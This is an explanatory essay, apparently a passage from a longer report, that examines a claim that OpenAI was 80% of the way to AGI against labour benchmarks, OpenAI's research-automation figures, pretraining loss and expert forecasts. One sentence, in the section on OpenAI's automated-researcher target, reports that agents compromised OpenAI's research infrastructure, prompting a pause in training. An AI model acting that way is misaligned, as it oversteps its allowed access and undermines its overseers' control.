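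Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*.

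By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Its score was at first 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Counting the other 22 as failures gave 14.6%, still far ahead of every other model. Astra did not yet have a score, but three earlier OpenAI models have taken both tests:

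| Model | GDPval, win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GDPval rate rose by 32 points, while the automation rate rose by less than one point, or two projects.

The kind of work explains more of this gap than the passing standard, which probably explains little because both tests compare AI with a paid professional and count a tie as a success. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or audio, which people produce in specialized graphical software. GDPval has more documents, spreadsheets and slides, which AI can often make by writing code. In one freelance project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model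 the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

Errors also compound over a whole project, but a single part that the AI can't do seems to cause more failures than an accumulation of small errors. If a project had 17 independent parts, and GPT-5.5 matched a professional on each part 84.9% of the time, it would match a professional on all of them about 6% of the time. That would account for the gap, but longer projects would then fail more often. Longer tasks do have lower win rates on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success stays flat or rises slightly with the time a project takes a person. Models finish some long projects in minutes but still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game.

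Neither test is a representative sample of remote work. GDPval overrepresents well-paid office jobs and the Remote Labor Index overrepresents design and media, so the true share of remote work GPT-5.5 could do was probably between 6% and 85%. Narrowing that range would take a lot of expensive human grading. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge calibrated on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human graders scored it at 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is good enough for tracking progress, but evaluating a claim of 80% requires accurate scores.

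The automation rate is rising fast. If the odds of success kept growing as they did between the first results and July 2026, the best model would reach 80% around the summer of 2027. But some of the increase came from better software around the models, including a second agent that critiques the first one's work until it passes review, and that improvement may not be repeatable.

### Work done on a computer

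Both tests leave out physical work, and so did the standard Brockman described in April, that AI could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Leaving it out raises the percentage a lot. In the example with three occupations, suppose that everything the care aides do apart from their five desk tasks is physical. Without those 51 hours, the system can do 40 of 49 hours instead of 40 of 100. That is 82%, still well short of "almost any". If this was Chen's standard too, his 80% could be accurate even if AI still couldn't do the work in most paid hours.

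The most direct evidence for this standard comes from tests of how well a model can operate a computer. In OSWorld-Verified, a model works in a real desktop environment, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%. In March GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, passing the human score of 72.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in April, another number close to 80% at about the time Brockman testified.

The same model, GPT-5.5, then scored lower on a new version of the test, reaching 47.5% on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% in July. Developers replace a benchmark when models get close to the top score, so a score of 80% can mean that the test is nearly due for replacement, not that models have nearly mastered the skill it tests.

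Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, calls computer use a hallmark feature of Astra. OpenAI's launch results show large gains over Sol, but the scores vary widely:

| Test | Content | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | finding the right item on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | working in desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
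| Agents' Last Exam | long professional workflows in 55 fields | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | professional work with software tools | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra almost always finds the right button, but that is only one part of a job, and it scores much lower on longer workflows. The 72.6% includes credit for partly finished tasks, so the share it fully completed may be lower. OpenAI gave no human scores for these four tests, but people scored only 72.4% on the older version of OSWorld, so Astra could be at or above the level of an ordinary office worker on the new one.

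A test on one organization's real work gave similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools on their own, which GDPval mostly doesn't require. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points on a grading rubric. This does not mean that Epoch could have handed over 65% of its work. Still, in a similar test that an Epoch researcher had tried earlier, AI failed every task.

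### Test results and use at work

Large effects of AI on the economy have so far been hard to find, though it is reasonable to expect them if AI can match professionals on 85% of tasks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of economic transformation by AI, seven of which showed no evidence of it as of May. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks are part of the reason for this mismatch. Besides the problem of benchmaxing, benchmark developers tend to calibrate their tests against earlier AI rather than people, and they choose tasks that are easy to grade.

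Patwardhan and colleagues instead attribute low use to adoption lagging behind ability. Electricity, airplanes and computers all took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. Low use in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do that year.

But slow adoption cannot explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the test does not depend on companies adopting AI. Evaluators gave GPT-5.5 each project and up to 24 hours to do it, and it fell short of a professional on 15 out of 16 projects. The model therefore lacked ability, at least in those kinds of work, in the same spring that it scored 84.9% on GDPval. Slow adoption and lack of ability probably both contribute to the gap, and slow adoption accounts for more of it in fields like programming, where models also do well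 on realistic tasks.

Paid work also changes as people adopt AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of work that people were doing by 2025. AI could do a growing share of that work while clients pay people for new work that neither test includes.

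## OpenAI's measurements of its own research

AI research is the paid work Chen knows best, and OpenAI collects figures on how much of this work agents do and how often they succeed. No source links these figures to his 80% estimate, but he runs the organization that produces them, and they concern an ability he has called one of its big goals, AI that can sustain research by itself.

### The automated research intern

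In fall 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached the goal. It defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person still chooses the question and can step in when the system goes wrong.

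The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI says that it met the goal "according to our measurements" but gives no required success rate. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured its own progress. That doesn't make the result wrong, and "can carry out" is a modest requirement. Still, OpenAI's evidence on long tasks is thin. The longest tasks for which its text gives a figure would take a person four to eight hours, and a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months. METR's later finding that recent models can finish week-long tasks is better support for OpenAI's claim, although METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

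### Hours, tokens and money

Much of the September report covers what OpenAI puts into research rather than what it gets out. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so a researcher who keeps three agents busy all day adds three. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the tenth who used the most were each using more than $7,000.

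These figures show that agents had become part of ordinary work, but they don't measure how much the agents achieved. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against concluding that research had become three times as fast. An agent that works all night without making progress adds more to the count than one that solves the same problem in ten minutes. The dollar figure has a similar flaw, because a price cut would lower it even if researchers used their agents exactly as before.

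In its methods appendix, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The usage figures cover most, but not all, of the tools. OpenAI also says that the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that success on real tasks could be more useful, though it is harder to measure.

OpenAI researchers' use of AI has grown very quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the researchers' use at list prices and found that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October, four times the August figure.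 But spending can't show how close OpenAI is to AGI, because no particular amount marks its arrival and OpenAI could spend more just by leaving more agents running.

### How often the agents succeed

A success rate does have a natural 100%. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18, dividing its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The most useful result is the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates each task would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates:

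| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, while the median researcher's spending on agents quadrupled in about two months. If Chen consulted these figures in August, he probably saw a success rate between those for March and October, far below 80%.

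Success rates depend even more on the kind of task than on its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent monitoring a run has plenty of readings to check for signs of trouble. Serving code has to work correctly and quickly with many other parts of a large system.

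The success rate therefore varies by 54 points depending on the task alone. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, the same agents would have an overall success rate of 74% when 90% of the tasks were monitoring, but 30% when 90% were serving code. The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve.

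Someone looking for an 80% success rate in these data can also find one by choosing short enough tasks. Naam finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Deciding whether an agent succeeded is also difficult. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

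Even a perfect success rate would not mean that agents could do all of OpenAI's research, because it covers only the tasks people chose to delegate:

share of research done by agents = share of work delegated × success rate on that work

If researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, agents would be doing 23% of the research. Both shares should be weighted by working time, since otherwise a quick check counts as much as a week of debugging. In September OpenAI said that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. An agent that completes every assigned experiment may be unable to help decide which experiments should get the company's computing power, which is part of Chen's job.

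Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to the share of all research, which makes it a better basis for a claim about automating research. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The estimate weights each task by the human working time it represents, and "led" means that Claude did most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% doesn't translate into a figure for OpenAI, because it describes a different company and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

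### Why research speeds up less than its parts

OpenAI cautioned in September that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". A research project needs an idea, code, computing power, an experiment and someone to interpret the results, and speeding up only some of these leaves the rest as bottlenecks. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law:

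overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ k)

Here a is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that agents speed up, and k is how many times faster those tasks become. If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speedup above 2.5, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research results than agents' running time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that the agents' own contribution is hard to isolate. Grendel1209 (2026), however, in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts of the November data as showing that lines of code per contributor had increased eightfold while experiments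 per researcher had nearly leveled out. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, since OpenAI's researchers should be getting a similar benefit from similar tools.

That goes too far, because experiments can become larger or better chosen without becoming more numerous, and a limited supply of chips could hold the number down even while the research improves. But the comparison is a good reason to distrust lines of code as a measure, though OpenAI lists them among its outputs. The output that matters for AGI is a more capable model, and writing more code doesn't necessarily produce one.

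In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 people without them, each person with agents is about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough calculation from a hypothetical question, but it suggests a much smaller benefit than October's figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

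In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' judgment. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So when Chen gave his estimate, OpenAI's agents were useful throughout the working day, but its best model had come mainly from human ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

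### The automated researcher and Altman's date

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that advances AI research under human supervision. Altman forecast an internal AGI by the end of 2026, about 15 months earlier. The two dates are compatible under the charter's definition of AGI. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so a system could outperform people at most paid work before it could choose AI experiments well.

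If AGI means self-sustained research, the order reverses. An automated researcher that needs human supervision is a step toward a system that doesn't, so AGI could not arrive before the automated researcher. If OpenAI doesn't reach its target until March 2028, the remaining 20% in Chen's estimate will take at least a year and a half, whereas Altman's date allows about four months.

A third possibility is that the automated researcher arrives before AGI in the charter's sense. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, which even an excellent automated researcher might be unable to do.

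March 2028 is also a deadline, so OpenAI could build the automated researcher sooner. Pachocki told TIME in August that Astra had met the goal for the intern, about a month before its deadline. But that is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the harder goal early, since the automated researcher would presumably need much better judgment. Safety may also slow the work down. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In September it said it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI could therefore choose to miss the March 2028 deadline, and a percentage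 that measures technical progress would not account for that choice.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI also measures progress by pretraining loss, which doesn't require anyone to choose tasks or judge whether an agent succeeded. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on this kind of prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, because most other techniques use abilities that models gain from it.

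Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and repeat this for the whole text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the n correct tokens. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2, or 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

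GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%. That increase looks small for such a large gain in ability, which is one reason the scale is hard to interpret.

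*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. Two straight lines fitted to the data show that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Chen would have been watching this for about half a year when he spoke to TIME. It may have contributed to his optimism, though nobody reports that he mentioned it.

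Loss gives a speed but no percentage, because there is no agreed value at which a model counts as AGI. The nearest thing to an end point in Pachocki's post is a range of about 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects "further transformative capabilities", but he doesn't equate it with AGI. Using it anyway gives these results for the model at 0.76:

| Starting loss | Final loss | Progress at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
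| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.70 | 79% |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.68 | 74% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.68 | 65% |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0 (perfect prediction) | 23% |

The 79% is close to Chen's 80%, but OpenAI may not have had that model when he gave his estimate. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining. The last row uses an end point that no model can reach, because even perfect reasoning could not always predict what a programmer will type next.

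The data can be used to estimate when OpenAI will reach a particular loss, but not when it will reach AGI. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take about five to six months at the recent speed and roughly three years at the old one. Which speed to use depends on why it changed. gw argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is catching up and won't last. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a rapid succession of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

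The acceleration could also come partly from the measurement. Newer OpenAI models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the scores need a correction to be comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart lacks this correction. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test set, which comes from its own code, is small.

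A larger problem is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. By that measure OpenAI made almost no progress, but it gained 30 percentage points on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone.

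Models with the same loss have also become more capable over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an overall measure of ability. At a fixed loss, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Any loss that researchers agreed on for AGI today would probably go out of date, because better training after pretraining would let a model with a higher loss reach the same ability. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to companies like OpenAI, but something similar seems to have happened there between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

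A sevenfold acceleration in loss also doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"), a Swedish news article, reports that ECI and another index of ability, MCI, show no matching break in their trends. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model can reason at length before answering a test question, but this doesn't lower its pretraining loss. Two models can therefore differ greatly in loss but less in ability, or the reverse.

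## Executive and expert judgment as a measure

Chen knew OpenAI's models and internal results well, and his 80% may have been his sense of how close AGI was rather than a calculation. AI researchers have given similar estimates before, and some are now old enough to check.

### Hanson's question

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research until 1993, returned to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance that had separated it from human abilities at the start of that period. A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed, and they had noticed no acceleration.

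Hanson kept asking researchers about their own subfields until 2017. He wanted them to judge each subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, since in hindsight anyone can define an area in which AI has done well. The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Some of them appear below, with the time left if progress had continued at the same pace:

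| Researcher and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | language | 10% | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | robotics | 5% | 380 |

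If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, then:

time left = T × (1 − f) ÷ f

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. A 5% answer from 2012 gives the same date, since it implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020. The same method gave the spring of 2029 for Chen's 80%.

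Hanson's percentages measure progress from about twenty years before each answer rather than from zero, so they aren't directly comparable with Chen's. But if Chen had the same start and end points in mind as the researchers of 2012, AI would have gone from 5–10% to 80% in 14 years, roughly 10 to 20 times as fast as in the two decades before.

### How the extrapolations turned out

The experts' answers about language were badly wrong. Cardie's implied that AI would reach human-level ability in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196, but GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' list in 2025. Robotics has stayed closer to the pessimistic answers, though it is now advancing quickly too.

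Even if the researchers judged the distance well, the extrapolated date could be useless, because the extrapolation assumes a constant speed. If a field had covered 5% of the distance by 2012 and its speed then doubled every three years, it would cover the other 95% in about 19 years, rather than the 380 years implied by a constant speed.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a larger survey than Hanson's, put his question to machine learning researchers. Respondents considered where their area was when they started (A), where it was now (B), and where it would need to be for roughly human-level ability at its tasks (C). They then estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered. Their answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

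Experience explains part of the difference. The eight respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield gave answers that implied 142 more years, while those with less than 10 years gave answers that implied 24. Both groups could have been describing the same history correctly. Suppose a field advances one percentage point a year for ten years and then four points a year for five, with 70 points remaining. Someone who was there for all 15 years saw an average of two points a year and expects another 35 years, while someone who arrived for the last five saw four points a year and expects 17.5. Chen came to AI from finance, and the projects he is known for date from the 2020s, so his sense of the pace comes from the fast years.

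The 2016 survey also asked researchers for dates, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported them for 32 milestones. The median answer for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition was 33.8 years, or about 2050. For routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, including coming up with the theorems, it was 43.4 years, or about 2060. AI was producing proofs of that standard by 2026, although people still chose the problems. Yet the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's newest robotics model successfully folded a pair of pants 40% of the time.

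The experts' forecasts were decades too late for mathematics and several years too early for laundry. An overall percentage like Chen's combines judgments about many such abilities. He could be right about every ability OpenAI's models already have and still misjudge which of the missing ones are hard to develop.

### Thompson's countdown

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 98% in August 2026, much higher than Chen's 80%. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant who once chaired Mensa International's committee for gifted families, sets the number himself, without a formula. When a new model, robot or paper comes out, he decides whether it brings AGI closer and by how much.

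Thompson defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of an average person and can act in the physical world. Matching an average person is an easier standard than the charter's "outperform humans", but the physical requirement makes it harder, and robots account for most of his recent changes. In his newsletter, *The Memo*, Thompson (2026) raised the countdown from 97% to 98% because Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a whole humanoid robot. He did not change it when Astra was released in September, but that month he raised it to 99% because a humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen. The remaining gap is mostly multi-step assembly by hand, such as putting together IKEA furniture.

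The model that made OpenAI's leaders optimistic therefore added nothing to Thompson's percentage. His estimate of 98% doesn't show that he was more optimistic about the technology than Chen, who estimated 80%, because the two men were probably measuring different things.

Thompson publishes milestones but hasn't kept to them. At around 80%, a machine was supposed to pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, making coffee in an unfamiliar house. The countdown reached 90% in March 2025, but Thompson's own table of abilities marks the coffee test as failed for that year. His scale is also compressed near the top. It rose 25 points between December 2022 and December 2023, but only four between September 2025 and September 2026. In 2023, readers fitted curves to his percentages and got four dates for AGI, from January 2025 to October 2026, all of which have passed.

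Estimates based on personal judgment can vary widely even when the reasons are public. Thompson, who publishes a list of his reasons, scored GPT-4 at 48%, while Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at 27%. He rejects their definition of AGI because he thinks it requires too much education and leaves out the body. Chen has published neither a list of reasons nor a definition of AGI.

### What an insider knows

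Chen's biggest advantage was that he had seen Astra and the internal results behind it, when almost everyone outside OpenAI had to rely on older models. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report on its research "unusually granular", but Chen could see far more than the company published. Even a few weeks can matter. A METR researcher made forecasts for 2026 on January 14, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) the following month that those about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

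Chen's access to OpenAI's internal results mainly helps him judge what its models can do now, which is only one part of the percentage. Nobody has built AGI, so no internal result can show him how much work is left. He might have the best information about the models' current abilities and still have only a slightly better idea than an outside researcher of what they still need.

He also had reasons to sound optimistic. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, reported on August 25 that OpenAI was aiming to sell shares to the public in 2027. Its annualized revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to more than $40 billion, but Anthropic's was $65 billion. Thompson's newsletter put OpenAI's planned valuation at more than $1 trillion. Because it was behind Anthropic, OpenAI had an obvious interest in persuading investors that it would be first to something much bigger than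 the current market. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) had already reported that many researchers saw AI leaders' claims of this kind as marketing spin that helped justify enormous investments.

Chen's estimate could be correct despite a motive to exaggerate, but given that motive, it would be stronger evidence if he faced consequences for being wrong. He faces almost none, since no later event could clearly contradict the 80% figure, whereas reporters can ask Altman about his forecast in January.

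Attachment to the work can distort judgment even when no money is at stake. Hanson left graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 after reading about AI demonstrations that made human-level AI seem near. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That lesson made him cautious, perhaps too cautious, and he still put human-level AI at around 2150 after GPT-3 appeared. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, so agreement among OpenAI's executives is weaker evidence than the same agreement among randomly chosen people.

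It is hard to tell whether the wave of departures from OpenAI in 2026 reflected doubts among some insiders. Two executives had gone on medical leave. Brad Lightcap, the longtime operations chief, left to work on things he thought the world would need to get right as AI grew more powerful, which sounds more like belief than doubt.

### OpenAI's earlier forecasts

OpenAI's leaders have a short and mixed record of forecasts with dates. The company set a September 2026 deadline for an automated research intern and said it had met that deadline.

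Altman did worse with a forecast about the wider economy. In early 2025 he expected the first agents to join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Palazzolo and Muppidi judged this overly optimistic in The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 68 million people, to use its ChatGPT Agent. Use peaked at four million paying subscribers around the July launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue, to $1.4 billion.

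The Information reported that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent, so low adoption was part of why Altman's forecast missed. By August 2026, OpenAI's own researchers were using agents in their daily work. The forecast seems to have come true later than he said, and first inside his own company.

Two forecasts are too few to establish a track record, but in these two OpenAI predicted its own technology better than it predicted what customers would do with it. This lends some support to Altman's forecast of an internal AGI, which doesn't depend on customers. The support is weakened because OpenAI also decided whether the intern goal had been met, and Altman will decide what to call AGI.

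People also tend to describe AGI as just out of reach. In an October 2023 interview quoted on Thompson's page, Altman defined AGI as "the thing we don't have quite yet" and said that OpenAI was getting close to the threshold. Under that definition, a company can remain 80% of the way to AGI indefinitely.

### Reactions to the August claims

Published reactions dealt more with Altman's date than with Chen's percentage. The main exception was TMTPost, which suspected that the 80% was marketing. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) was far more excited, although the newsletter normally avoids AGI timelines because they are "so ill defined and unaccountable". The article, which ended with "Start the clock", pointed out that Pachocki's research intern had arrived on target.

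Others thought 80% was too low. Paul Graham, the investor and programmer, argued in August that anyone in 1980 would have called current models AGI, and that people were now unsure only because they were "standing on the finish line". OpenAI's chief futurist suggested in Achiam and Jaffee's *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026), three weeks before the TIME article, that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully realizing it. Chen was therefore one of the more cautious voices at OpenAI that month.

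In April, Buntz contrasted Brockman's "70-80%" with Gary Marcus's view that AGI was nowhere close. Marcus also co-wrote the paper that scored GPT-5 at 57%. His view and that score are compatible if the missing abilities are much harder than the ones AI already has, which is a good reason not to read any of these percentages as a measure of time.

### Outside forecasts and their end points

Most outsiders give dates for AGI rather than percentages. Three forecasts from 2026 cover much of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The podcaster Patel said he had changed his mind on November 13 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimates two weeks later in a debate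 on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | End point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
| Institute's superforecasters | the same | 2047 (median) |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
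| Erdil | full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Erdil | an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | about a 20% chance before 2029 |

The institute's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century at all.

Much of the gap between the institute's panel and OpenAI comes from their different end points. The charter requires AI to outperform people at "most" valuable work, while the panel's milestone isn't met if even one desk occupation remains out of reach. Suppose AI overtakes 90th-percentile professionals in one occupation after another at a steady rate from 2025 to 2050. It would pass "most" in 2037 and "every" in 2050, so the same forecast would give dates more than twelve years apart. That is about half of the 24 years between Altman's forecast and the median expert's. If AI overtook professionals in most occupations early but took decades longer in a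 few, the different end points could explain nearly all of the gap. An expert who expects the panel's milestone in 2050 could then accept Chen's 80% without contradiction.

Futures of Intelligence (2026) makes a similar distinction. It forecasts human-level ability at all screen-based work in 2031–2034 and, in 2038–2048, AI that transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.

Even small changes in wording can change the answers. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other researchers, asked about automating every occupation, put the 50% point at 122 years, even though occupations are made of tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique of another of the institute's panels, mentions a 2023 survey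 on human extinction in which the wording of a question changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

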